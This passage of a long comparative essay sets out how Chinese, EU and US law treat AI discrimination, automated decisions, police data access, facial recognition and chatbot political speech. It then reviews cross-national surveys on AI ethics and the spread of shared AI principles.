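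The AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to prevent those biases. To do this, they may need to know people's ethnicity or religion, which European privacy law usually stops them from collecting. The new Article 4a lets providers use such data when it is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, as long as they secure it and delete it afterwards. The chatbot's provider may use this exception too, but if the chatbot is not high-risk, the Article does not require the provider to check for bias.

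The other new duty is the fundamental rights impact assessment in the European Commission's *Article 27*. Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must do one before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe whom the system could harm and how, who will oversee it, and how people can complain. They then send the results to a regulator. A welfare office with a system like SyRI would have had to consider false accusations in advance. But the office does its own assessment, and Article 27 does not forbid it to use the system after a bad result. Most private employers do not have to do an assessment, although hiring is on the high-risk list.

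American law used to be close to the European test, and helped to inspire it. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled against a power company whose diploma and test requirements had little to do with the jobs and kept out most Black applicants. Congress wrote this principle, known as disparate impact, into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991 (42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2(k)). If an AI hiring tool passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's pass rate is 60% of the men's. Under federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 80% is a warning sign, and the employer may have to show that the tool is job-related and necessary for the business.

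The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact liability. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of every rule that includes it, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told its investigators to close all pending disparate-impact charges, as Dorsey & Whitney (2025) reported. The consumer finance regulator dropped the disparate-impact test for lending in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). The departments of justice, transportation, labour and health have removed disparate-impact liability from their rules for organisations that receive federal money.

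In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's reading of Title VII is unconstitutional. According to a Justice Department summary, under the new interpretation an employer needs to show only that its screening tool is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. A rejected applicant would have to prove that the tool directly caused the gap and name an alternative that works equally well for the employer, and few applicants know enough about an AI tool to do that.

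The retreat is incomplete because private plaintiffs can still sue under the statute, as HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) points out. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey have also kept strict lending rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. But Law360's *Employment Authority* reported in October 2026 that a disparate-impact case is on its way to the Supreme Court, so private plaintiffs' position may weaken too.

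The dispute over Colorado's 2024 AI law shows how far American and European law have diverged. The law required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination, much as Article 10 of the EU AI Act does. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in April 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the suit, arguing that a duty to prevent unintended disparities violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the state replaced the law in May with one that drops the duty. No court had ruled on the Justice Department's argument by then.

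If it was, American governments could not pass a law like Article 10. A company could still sell the same hiring tool in Paris and Houston. Suppose the tool marks applicants down for gaps in employment, a criterion that affects more women than men and does not predict job performance. The provider could remove that criterion for everyone without breaking the law in either place. It could not add points to women's scores, because Title VII has forbidden that since 1991 and EU law would rarely allow it either.

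### Prices, couriers and older users in China

Chinese law also bans discrimination against groups, but it has no comparable general test for unequal results. Its most distinctive fairness rules address specific ways platforms mistreat people. They are in the Provisions on algorithmic recommendation, which took effect in March 2022.

Article 21 forbids platforms from charging customers unreasonably different prices based on their habits or preferences. Chinese shoppers had complained for years that loyal customers paid more than new ones for the same hotel room. The EU and New York State mainly require sellers to disclose that they have personalised a price.

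Article 20 requires platforms to protect workers' pay and rest when they design the algorithms that assign orders and set pay, hours and penalties. In 2020 a Chinese magazine had described couriers who ran red lights because the algorithm kept cutting the time allowed for deliveries. Article 19 requires services to meet older people's needs, such as travel and medical care, and to protect them from online fraud. Many older people had struggled during the pandemic, when they needed a health code on a smartphone to board buses or enter hospitals.

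Article 19 fits the Confucian concern for parents, but an ageing population and a run of bad publicity explain it at least as easily. A European trade unionist could easily support Article 20. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work has similar aims and requires a human to make any decision to dismiss a worker. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

The larger difference is in who can use the rules. Trade unions brought the case against Deliveroo, while a courier in Shenzhen depends on officials to act. Chen Guojiang, who organised couriers in Beijing and criticised the platforms, spent most of 2021 in detention. The Provisions also leave penalties for breaking these three articles to other laws. They have still had some effect, since regulators ran a campaign from late 2024 that covered both price discrimination and couriers' delivery times.

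### Caste, which none of the three lists names

All these rules assume that lawmakers know which groups to protect. Sambasivan and colleagues tested that assumption in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), now the standard example of fairness categories that do not suit every country. They interviewed 36 researchers, activists and other experts on India and studied how institutions there were using AI. Most research on fair algorithms had grown out of American concerns, especially race and gender. In India, caste and religion matter at least as much, and a surname can reveal both.

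Adding caste to the list of categories would not have solved the problem. Sambasivan and colleagues found that the data was often unreliable. About half the population was offline. Women often shared a phone with their family, so one customer's profile could describe three people. When richer users reported the neighbourhoods of Muslims or Dalits (people the caste system treated as "untouchable"), safety apps could mark those areas as dangerous. The usual remedies also assume that people harmed by an algorithm can find out and complain, which many Indians could not.

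Later tests support the worry about caste. In 2024 Khandelwal and colleagues asked language models to choose between stereotyped and non-stereotyped versions of sentences about Indian groups. Three OpenAI models, the newest of them GPT-3.5, chose the stereotype in 63% to 79% of the sentences about caste. Models generally did worse on Indian stereotypes than on the race and gender stereotypes that Western researchers had studied longer. In the same kind of test, run by *MIT Technology Review* in 2025, GPT-5 chose the stereotype about three quarters of the time. Two years of general progress had not fixed the problem, though newer models may do better.

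A provider could pass an American or European audit for race and sex and still sell a hiring tool that ranks Indian applicants by surname. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights comes closest to covering this, because Article 21 lists "social origin" and "birth" (also language, which matters for the chatbot's worse answers). But the Charter binds governments far more than companies. The UN treaty against racial discrimination covers "descent". Its monitoring committee said in 2002 that this includes caste, but the Indian government disagrees. A global rule that copied any one country's list would therefore miss people. A rule that banned unjustified disadvantage for any social group, and let each country name its own groups, would miss fewer, but a government could leave a group out.

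### Automated decisions: two articles that nearly match

Suppose a bank's AI system refuses the shopkeeper a loan and no employee looks at the application. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets people refuse a decision made only by automated means if it has a major influence on their rights and interests.

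The two texts are so similar that the shopkeeper's lawyer could use much the same letter in Paris and Shenzhen, but each is stronger in some respects. China's Article 24 includes a right to an explanation, while the GDPR's equivalent is scattered over several articles and became reasonably clear only when the EU's Court of Justice ruled on it in 2025. Article 24 also covers unfair pricing and has no list of exceptions, whereas the GDPR's Article 22 permits automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. For decisions based on a contract or consent, Article 22 guarantees that the person can reach a human and contest the result. Article 24 does not spell out these rights.

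European courts have interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR broadly. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it, so a bank can't avoid the article by having a clerk approve whatever the score suggests. The Commission has proposed making automated decisions easier to justify under a contract. That proposal was still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

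The United States has no general federal privacy law. A lender that refuses the shopkeeper must give its reasons, but the shopkeeper has no federal right to have a person make the decision. California will require many businesses to let people opt out of some automated decisions from January 2027. On this topic, Chinese law is closer to European law than American law is.

### When the state wants the data

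The resemblance ends when the police make the request. In the earlier example, officers wanted the names of everyone who had asked a chatbot for a leaflet against the head of government.

In Shenzhen, the provider would have to cooperate. Article 35 of China's Data Security Law requires companies to comply when the police or state security bodies request data. Those bodies must first go through "strict" approval procedures, but the approval comes from within the state. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law adds a general duty to support intelligence work. The Personal Information Protection Law requires government bodies to stay within their legal powers. But its Article 35 excuses them from notifying people if this would impede their work, and under its Article 68 a body that breaks the rules answers to its superiors. The user who asked for the leaflet could not expect an independent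 court to stop the request.

In Paris, police data falls under a separate EU directive and national law, and much intelligence work is outside EU law. Judges have repeatedly stopped European governments from keeping everyone's phone and internet records. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that police need prior approval from a court or an independent authority before they can see records that reveal a person's private life.

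In Houston, the police would usually need a warrant from a judge, and they might need nothing more. After an arson attack killed five people in Denver in 2020, police got a warrant for Google's records of who had searched for the address. Colorado's highest court allowed the evidence in 2023. A judge should be far less willing to approve a list of people who wanted a political leaflet, because criticising the government is not a crime.

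The laws can also contradict each other. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, can require American companies to hand over data they hold abroad. Article 48 of the GDPR generally bars recognition of foreign orders that aren't based on a treaty, and Article 41 of the Chinese privacy law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official permission. A provider with users in all three places could break one law by obeying another. Keeping each country's data with a separate local company reduces the risk, but then the provider is no longer really selling one service.

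### Facial recognition

China's rules on facial recognition are also strict towards companies and permissive towards the state. Article 26 of its privacy law allows cameras that identify people in public places only if they are necessary for public security and marked with clear signs. Under measures in force since June 2025, a company can't make a face scan the only way to verify someone if another method would work. A law lecturer in Hangzhou, Guo Bing, had already sued a safari park that replaced its fingerprint gates with face scanners, and a court ordered the park to delete his data. But "public security" covers most of what the police want to do with a camera, and they don't need a court's approval.

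The EU restricts the police much more. Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act bans them from using live facial recognition to identify people in public, except to find victims and missing people, prevent a serious threat such as a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in serious crimes. Each use needs approval from a court or an independent authority, within 24 hours if the case is urgent. Critics fairly object that the exceptions are broad. Article 5(1)(e) also bans companies from building face databases by scraping the internet indiscriminately. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that European regulators had already fined the American company Clearview AI for this under the GDPR.

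Clearview's main customers are American police forces, which can mostly use its product legally. No general federal law covers facial recognition, though some cities restrict police use. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face, and it lets people sue companies that don't. A shopper in Chicago therefore has a stronger claim against a store that scans their face without consent than a shopper in most other American cities. Surveys are better evidence than statutes of whether people in the three places want such limits.

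### Political speech

Article 4 of China's Interim Measures requires AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values", and a technical standard from February 2024 turned this vague requirement into a test. Providers had to write at least 500 questions that their model should refuse, and it had to refuse at least 95% of them. They also had to write at least 500 that it should answer, including questions on China's political system and history, and it could refuse no more than 5% of those. To pass, a provider therefore needs a model that discusses politics in an acceptable way rather than avoiding the subject altogether.

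American governments could not impose such a test on the public. The First Amendment lets them punish narrow categories of speech, such as threats and incitement to imminent violence, but they can't ban criticism of officials or require praise. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is itself protected speech. The judge in Megan Garcia's case was not ready to say that it was. In Colorado, xAI argued that its outputs are protected and that the state's law would force them to conform to official views, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). The leaflet would probably be protected either way, because the user has a right to publish it.

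The federal government can still choose what it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and that act as "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and it gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma. This rule is much weaker than the Chinese one, because a company that ignores it loses federal customers but can still serve everyone else. Under official guidance from December 2025, agencies mostly ask suppliers for documentation. But the order is not very neutral itself, since it names only one side's ideology. A company that trains one model for all its customers also has a reason to adjust that model for everyone.

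European governments ban more speech than American ones and far less than the Chinese government. A 2008 EU decision requires member states to punish incitement to racial or religious hatred, and Germany punishes Holocaust denial. Germans can legally criticise the chancellor's policies, but section 188 of the criminal code punishes some insults to politicians more severely than insults to other people. In 2024 police searched the home of a Bavarian pensioner who had shared an image calling the economy minister an idiot.

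Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that hosts users' posts can be liable for illegal ones if it knows about them and leaves them up (Article 6), but governments can't order it to monitor everything its users write (Article 8). China's rules require something close to that general monitoring. The EU Act is awkward to apply to chatbots because a chatbot writes its own text.

The three systems agree most on sexual images. The EU's new bans in Article 5(1)(ba) and (bb) cover tools made to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, and tools that could easily produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. The regulation describes the bans as closely tailored limits on free expression. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 punishes people who publish sexual images of real people without their consent, and China bans obscene material in general.

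Most of these differences do not prevent a company from selling one product everywhere, since it can adopt the strictest rule on each point. The same is true of the leaflet, at least on paper, because no American or European law requires a private chatbot to write one. Texas bans AI built with the sole intent of restricting constitutional rights, but a provider that refuses to write leaflets in order to stay in the Chinese market has a different aim. The provider could therefore obey all three systems by refusing everywhere, but it would then be applying Chinese restrictions to users in Paris and Houston. A strict conflict arises only when one government demands what another forbids, as in the last two rows.

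| Topic | China | European Union | United States | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate discrimination by race or sex | Banned | Banned | Banned | Agree |
| Sexual images of real people without consent | Banned as obscene | Ban covers the tools | Ban covers publication | Agree on the harm |
| Unintended unequal results | Duty to prevent discrimination, but no clear test | Illegal unless justified | Private suits remain; federal enforcement has mostly ended | Differ in degree |
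| Personalised prices | Unreasonable differences banned | Disclosure | Disclosure in New York | Differ in degree |
| Fully automated decisions | Right to refuse and to an explanation | Right to refuse, with exceptions | No general federal right | Differ in degree |
| Live facial recognition by police | Allowed for public security | Banned, with exceptions that need approval | Depends on state and city | Differ in degree |
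| Criticism of the government | Providers must block much of it | Protected, apart from some insults and hate speech | Protected | One product can comply only by refusing everywhere |
| Political stance of a chatbot | Must uphold Core Socialist Values | No required stance | Must be neutral if sold to federal agencies | Conflict: one model cannot serve both the Chinese public and US agencies |
| Foreign police requests for data | Official permission needed | Treaty generally needed | Companies can have to hand over data held abroad | Conflict: obeying one order can break another law |

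## What surveys and experiments show about moral differences

A government can pass a law that most of its people dislike, so the moral differences between people in China, Europe and the United States may be larger or smaller than the differences between their laws. Surveys and experiments measure the moral differences more directly. They show that people in most countries tend to favor the same broad priorities, though much more strongly in some countries than in others. On a few specific questions, people in different countries tend to hold opposite views.

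### Forty million choices about car crashes

The largest of these studies began in June 2016, when researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere launched a website called the Moral Machine. Visitors chose which of two groups a self-driving car should kill when it could not save both. For instance, the car could drive on and hit three elderly people who were crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.6 million of these choices from 233 countries and territories.

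Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Being young instead of old raised a character's chance of survival by 49 percentage points. Visitors also tended to spare people who were crossing legally and, to a lesser extent, women, fit people and people of high status.

Awad and colleagues then grouped 130 countries by how similar their preferences were and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French ties. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Respect for elders may explain the Eastern result, but Confucianism specifically would not explain it in Indonesia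 or Saudi Arabia.

Some differences correlated with conditions in people's countries. Participants from countries with weak legal institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers, and those from more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more. Awad and colleagues did not try to establish what caused these differences.

The clusters show how countries compare with one another, not which way each country leans. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, use the same data as a benchmark for language models. They point out that all 117 countries ranked on the project's website preferred to spare more people, younger people and people of higher status. On the website's scale for sparing more people, the United States scores 0.68 and Japan scores 0. Japanese visitors still preferred to save the larger group, but their preference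 was the weakest of any country ranked.

### The missing option

The Moral Machine's visitors found the site themselves and were not selected to represent their countries. Awad and colleagues say they probably resemble internet users who are interested in driverless cars. Farmers in rural Pakistan, for example, were unlikely to take part.

The more serious criticism is that visitors could not ask the car to treat people equally. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested the effect of this limitation in a study of about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain. When participants had to choose between killing men and killing women, 87.7% saved the women. When another group could also choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9% did so.

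Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the third option, equal treatment, sounded nicer because it left out the word "kill". Bigman and Gray had tried a version that mentioned killing, and 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender, although support for equal treatment fell noticeably on half of the questions. Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from more than 585,000 visitors who used sliders to show how much each factor should matter and could choose the midpoint. Most still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people who crossed legally, but on social status the most common answer was now equality. This evidence is imperfect too, because the sliders started at positions estimated from each visitor's earlier choices, which may have encouraged people to repeat those choices.

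The preference for saving more people appears with both methods. The preference for high status looks like a bias that people would disown if asked, so differences in its strength between countries are weak evidence of what people there would want in a rule. Whether age should matter remains unsettled, since about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally. Germany's official guidelines for automated driving also prohibit distinctions by age. Bigman and Gray did not test anyone in the Eastern or Southern clusters, where people might choose equality more or less often.

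### Seven countries choose between AI rules

Most AI law has little to do with car crashes. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a survey about AI rules themselves, conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, including at least 2,000 in each country.

The study used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages of features. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare, and picked one proposal from each pair. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation. Either governments or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally. A computer combined these features at random. Someone may pick a safety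 proposal because it is international, but over many random combinations the other features even out, leaving the effect of safety.

Overall, respondents chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44% of the time, a 12-point gap. The 56% is not the share of people who prefer safety. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so respondents could not choose between safety and innovation. In the remaining pairs, they must have chosen safety about 61% of the time to produce the overall result. Even that figure could arise if 22% of respondents always chose safety and 78% ignored the aim. Respondents also favoured whichever proposal was listed first, by nearly 12 points. The random design stops this habit from distorting the results, but the similar size of the two effects suggests that the average preference for safety is moderate.

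The table gives each country's average support for regulating AI, on a scale from 1 to 7, followed by the three gaps in percentage points. A minus sign means respondents preferred the second option. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant, so chance could fairly easily have produced them.

| Country | Support for regulation | Safety over innovation | Governments over firms | International over national |
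|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.3 | 9 | −3 | 5 |
| China | 5.6 | (1) | 10 | −4 |
| Germany | 5.3 | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| India | 4.8 | (3) | (2) | 5 |
| South Africa | 5.1 | 14 | (−3) | 7 |
| United Kingdom | 5.5 | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| United States | 5.4 | 17 | 3 | (0) |

Chinese respondents supported regulation more than respondents in any other country surveyed, but showed little preference between safety and innovation as its aim. The difference did not meet Lundgren and Tallberg's 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.072). Chinese respondents also preferred national rules to international ones, while Americans had no clear preference between the two. Brazilians slightly favoured letting technology firms regulate themselves.

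Lundgren and Tallberg write that citizens in all seven countries put safety first, but this slightly overstates the results for China and India. In those two countries, the preference is statistically significant only without the survey weights, which correct for groups that the sample underrepresents. The weights matter a lot in India, where only 5% of respondents had little schooling and the survey company gave some answers about 17 times the normal weight.

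The 12-point average also gives the seven countries almost equal weight, although most of their combined population lives in China and India. Weighting by population would shrink the gap to roughly 5 points. Which figure better represents "the public" depends on how national preferences should be combined, which cannot be determined from any survey.

A proposal for safety rules, written by governments and applied internationally, still did fairly well in all seven countries. The estimates imply that respondents would choose it about 54% of the time in China and 65% in Germany and Britain, with the other four countries in between, compared with 50% for an average proposal. Chinese respondents would usually prefer a national version, but that is a much smaller obstacle to a common rule than outright opposition. On average, respondents rated even the less popular features above the middle of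 the scale.

Agreement is weaker on military AI, where the case for a common rule is strongest. Across the whole sample, the preference for international rules was larger for warfare (5 points) than for policing or the workplace (about 2 points each). But in the two countries whose agreement would matter most, Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules for military AI, and Americans again had no significant preference.

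Some of the disagreement about safety may be about facts. Respondents who thought AI was risky favoured safety more, while whether they were on the left or right made little difference. Chinese respondents were the most optimistic about AI. They may value safety as much as Germans do but expect less harm. If so, a serious accident could bring the two publics closer.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that current policy differs from public opinion, most of all in the United States. Their data support this on safety, which American respondents preferred by 17 points while their government emphasises innovation. On international rules, the data don't show that the American public sides with either the administration or its critics.

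Well-educated, well-paid professionals cared less about safety, and more about putting governments in charge, than people with none of those advantages. If that is right, the people who usually write AI rules differ from many of those who live under them. But the comparison pools all seven countries, and high earners made up 48% of the Indian sample and only 13% of the German one, so some of the gap may reflect differences between countries rather than classes.

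### Cameras that name jaywalkers

Abstract questions about safety can hide disagreements that appear when people judge a particular system. *AI Eyes on the Road* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) asked about three kinds of traffic surveillance: ordinary cameras with human operators, a system that used AI to spot offences, and one that also identified offenders by their faces and displayed their photographs, names and identity numbers on a roadside screen. After excluding incomplete and hasty responses, the sample was 197 people in China, 201 in Europe and 203 in the United States.

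People in all three places accepted ordinary cameras about equally, with averages between 4.9 and 5.0 on a seven-point scale. For AI cameras, the average stayed at 5.0 in China but fell to 4.0 in Europe and 3.7 in the United States. For the cameras that name offenders, it was 4.8 in China but below the midpoint in Europe (3.0) and the United States (3.2), where respondents on average leaned towards rejecting them.

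Wang and colleagues also express these gaps in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers vary. Chinese acceptance of AI cameras was 1.04 standard deviations above European acceptance and 1.30 above American. For public shaming, the gaps were 1.76 and 1.58. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. These figures probably overstate the gaps somewhat, because the calculation seems to leave out lasting differences between individuals. Still, a difference of nearly two points on a seven-point scale is large.

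The result for ordinary cameras is evidence against the idea that Chinese people simply care less about being watched. Wang and colleagues suggest that Chinese respondents are more used to AI in daily life, from payments to policing. Trust in the authorities who run the cameras could also matter. The study tested neither explanation. Chinese respondents also had some reservations about public shaming, since they accepted it slightly less than AI cameras that name nobody.

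This sample is much weaker than Lundgren and Tallberg's. Wang and colleagues recruited some participants through other participants, did not ask about education, and offered the questionnaire only in English and Chinese, so many Europeans must have answered in a second language. The last system also combined facial recognition, naming and public display, so nobody can tell which feature Europeans and Americans disliked most.

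### Differences within countries and between them

A country's average does not show how much its people disagree. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined this using three large sets of surveys, two of which covered more than 60 countries each. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most, and concluded that strong claims about culture determining values are wrong.

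People nearly everywhere rated values associated with autonomy, relationships and competence as highly important. This counts against assigning autonomy to the West and relationships to the rest of the world. But people in two countries can value both highly and still disagree about which should take priority when, for example, a son wants to install a camera in his mother's home.

The only exception was conformity, which covers values such as obedience and politeness. Its pattern suggested that countries have distinct shared cultures. Public shaming and the refusal to write a leaflet against the head of government both concern how a society treats people who don't conform, so countries might be expected to differ more on these questions. This link is a guess, because Wang and colleagues did not measure conformity.

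Countries can favour opposite laws even if, as people often say when summarising such research, values vary more within countries than between them. Suppose 55% of people in one country and 45% in another want to ban cameras that name jaywalkers. Referendums would produce opposite laws, but the difference between the countries would account for only 1% of the variation in people's answers. Even if the figures were 80% and 20%, it would account for just 36%. Careless answers also inflate the variation within countries, because they look like disagreement. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, 39% of respondents failed a demanding test of whether they were reading the questions, although the main results held among those who passed.

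Because people within a country disagree about morals, any national AI law overrules some citizens. A global rule would overrule many of the same people, so this disagreement is not an argument for a global rule.

### What people were not asked, or may not say

Most of the world is missing from this research. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI. Of these, 28.3% covered the United States, 8.4% covered China, and only 10.4% compared several countries. Lundgren and Tallberg included one African country and none from the Middle East. Their respondents came from online panels, which rarely reach people without internet access.

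The surveys also leave out the questions on which national laws differ most. Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask who should pay when a chatbot falsely says that someone has a criminal conviction, and neither they nor Wang and colleagues asked whether a chatbot should write a political leaflet. People who agree that AI should be safe may disagree about whether such a leaflet is dangerous.

People in China may also not feel free to answer surveys honestly. Researchers can test for this with a list experiment, in which respondents say how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. The researchers add a sensitive statement to half of the lists and compare the averages. In 2024 the political scientist Erin Baggott Carter and two colleagues reported that over 90% of Chinese respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did so in list experiments.

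AI regulation is a less dangerous subject than the Party, and a conjoint experiment gives respondents some protection because they pick a package without having to say which feature decided their choice. Even so, respondents' caution could inflate the strong Chinese preference for government over companies. Lundgren and Tallberg do not discuss this among the limitations of their study. Anonymity cannot solve the whole problem, because censorship also affects which arguments people have heard before they form an opinion, and someone who has never read a criticism of facial recognition may sincerely approve of it.

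### From what people want to what is right

Even an honest and representative poll would only show what people want. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, warn against inferring what is right from such facts alone. Dishonesty is not ethical just because few people are honest. A designer could add the premise that machines ought to reflect people's observed preferences, but that would imply that a machine in a racist society ought to be racist.

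Kim and colleagues apply this to the Moral Machine, which never asked visitors to choose between victims of different races. Leaving race out was surely right, but it was a moral decision that the experiment's researchers made before they collected any data. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers may reject a popular preference, such as the one for sparing children, but should be ready to explain why.

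Differences in poll results don't always justify different rules, even for relativists, who think an act can be right for one society and wrong for another. *The Relativistic Car*, a paper on the ethics of self-driving vehicles, explains that relativists reach different verdicts for two societies only if the dominant beliefs in those societies conflict. Most of the Moral Machine's findings are differences in how strongly people hold a preference, so even a relativist would have little reason to want a different rule in Japan about saving the larger group. Public shaming of jaywalkers is a better candidate for different rules, because the averages fall on opposite sides of the midpoint.

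A better reason to consult polls is that people should have a say in the rules they live under. Lundgren and Tallberg add the practical reason that people are more likely to trust and obey rules that match their preferences. Both reasons give public opinion weight without making it infallible, and both leave room for rights that a majority cannot vote away. The jaywalker on the screen may need such rights even in a city where most people approve of the screen.

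## How far shared wording has led to shared rules

Governments, companies and campaign groups have been publishing principles for AI since the mid-2010s, and these texts resemble one another much more than national laws do. Most of them favour transparency, fairness and privacy. But this does not amount to agreement on rules, and much is still disputed.

### Counting principles

People usually cite *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, the 2019 review whose regional gaps the decolonial critics point to. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena tagged passages in its 84 documents by topic and sorted the tags into 11 broad principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, and privacy in 47, but no principle appeared in all 84.

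In 2023 Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues published a larger count, *Worldwide AI ethics*, which found 17 principles in 200 documents. Transparency was again the most common, appearing in about 82% of the documents, and fairness appeared in about three quarters. Both shares are slightly lower than in the 2019 study, but the two studies defined their categories differently, so the drop means little. South America, Africa and Oceania together supplied under 5% of the documents.

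These figures measure how many documents mention a topic. The 2019 category for fairness included equality, diversity, accessibility, freedom from bias and the chance to challenge a decision. A company that promises to make its chatbot work for blind users would count as supporting fairness, and so would a ministry that wants to spread AI's benefits to poor provinces. Neither would have promised anything to an immigrant who gets worse answers because of her English. A single sentence on a topic also counts as much as a whole chapter, whether or not anyone acts on either.

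### The same words in Chinese and European principles

Pascale Fung, a computer scientist in Hong Kong, and the philosopher Hubert Etienne compared two sets of AI principles from 2019, one by a Chinese government committee and the other by an expert group advising the European Commission. Both sets include fairness, privacy, safety and transparency.

Chinese and European texts on AI ethics mean different things by "fairness" and "privacy", as Fung explains in *Can China and Europe find common ground on AI ethics?* The European passages on fairness mainly protect particular groups, such as those defined by gender, ethnicity or disability. The Chinese passages call for upgrading all industries, narrowing the gaps between regions and preventing data monopolies. The European text requires AI to be fair, while the Chinese text asks developers to eliminate discrimination "as much as possible".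 On privacy, both texts restrict companies, but only the European one also restricts the state.

Suppose the chatbot's provider can afford either to improve its answers for immigrants or to bring the service to a remote province. The European wording favours the first and the Chinese wording the second, though both texts endorse fairness.

Fung traces the differences to the contrast between Confucian harmony and the Enlightenment, and adds that Chinese citizens readily accept the state's access to their data. Little evidence supports this explanation. The soft Chinese wording was also a poor guide to Chinese law. Fung thought it left little room for regulation, yet China had binding rules on recommendation algorithms less than three years after the committee published its principles.

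Fung is right that the two texts don't contradict each other and suggests that countries might benefit from adopting both. But a provider that adopted both would still have to choose between the immigrants and the province.

Shared wording has most clearly become shared law in the definition of an AI system. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted AI principles in May 2019, and the G20, which includes China, endorsed principles drawn from them a month later. In 2023 the OECD revised its definition of an AI system to, roughly, a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty both use nearly the same words. The shared definition helps a company work out which of its products the law covers, but not what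 duties it has to the people who use them.

### UNESCO's Recommendation

The 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* without a vote in November 2021. It is more specific than most such texts, saying for example that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The Chinese government supported it and went on running one of the world's largest networks of surveillance cameras. It could do both because the Recommendation is not legally binding and only asks members to report on what they have done.

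During the negotiations, the value of "living in harmony and peace" in a 2020 draft became "peaceful, just and interconnected societies" in the final text. The change added "just" and removed "harmony", a word Chinese diplomats favour.

The Recommendation has had some practical effect, mostly in countries that were still writing their first AI policies. UNESCO helps governments assess how ready they are for AI, and the Maldives says it has completed the first such assessment in South Asia. An assessment can reveal that a country has no data protection authority, but the government still has to create one.

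The United States had left UNESCO at the end of 2018, so it was not among the 193. It rejoined in July 2023, but two years later the Trump administration announced that the country would leave again at the end of December 2026, complaining of "divisive social and cultural causes" and of Palestinian membership. Leaving will take the country with most of the leading AI companies out of the reporting system, but it will not free the United States from any AI duty, because the Recommendation never created one.

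### Two resolutions in 2024

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, drafted by the United States and co-sponsored by more than 120 countries, including China. The resolution calls on states not to use AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. American officials said the negotiations had involved "lots of heated conversations". In July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on building AI capacity, which the United States co-sponsored. That resolution also calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment", a phrase that Chinese diplomats can use against American export controls.

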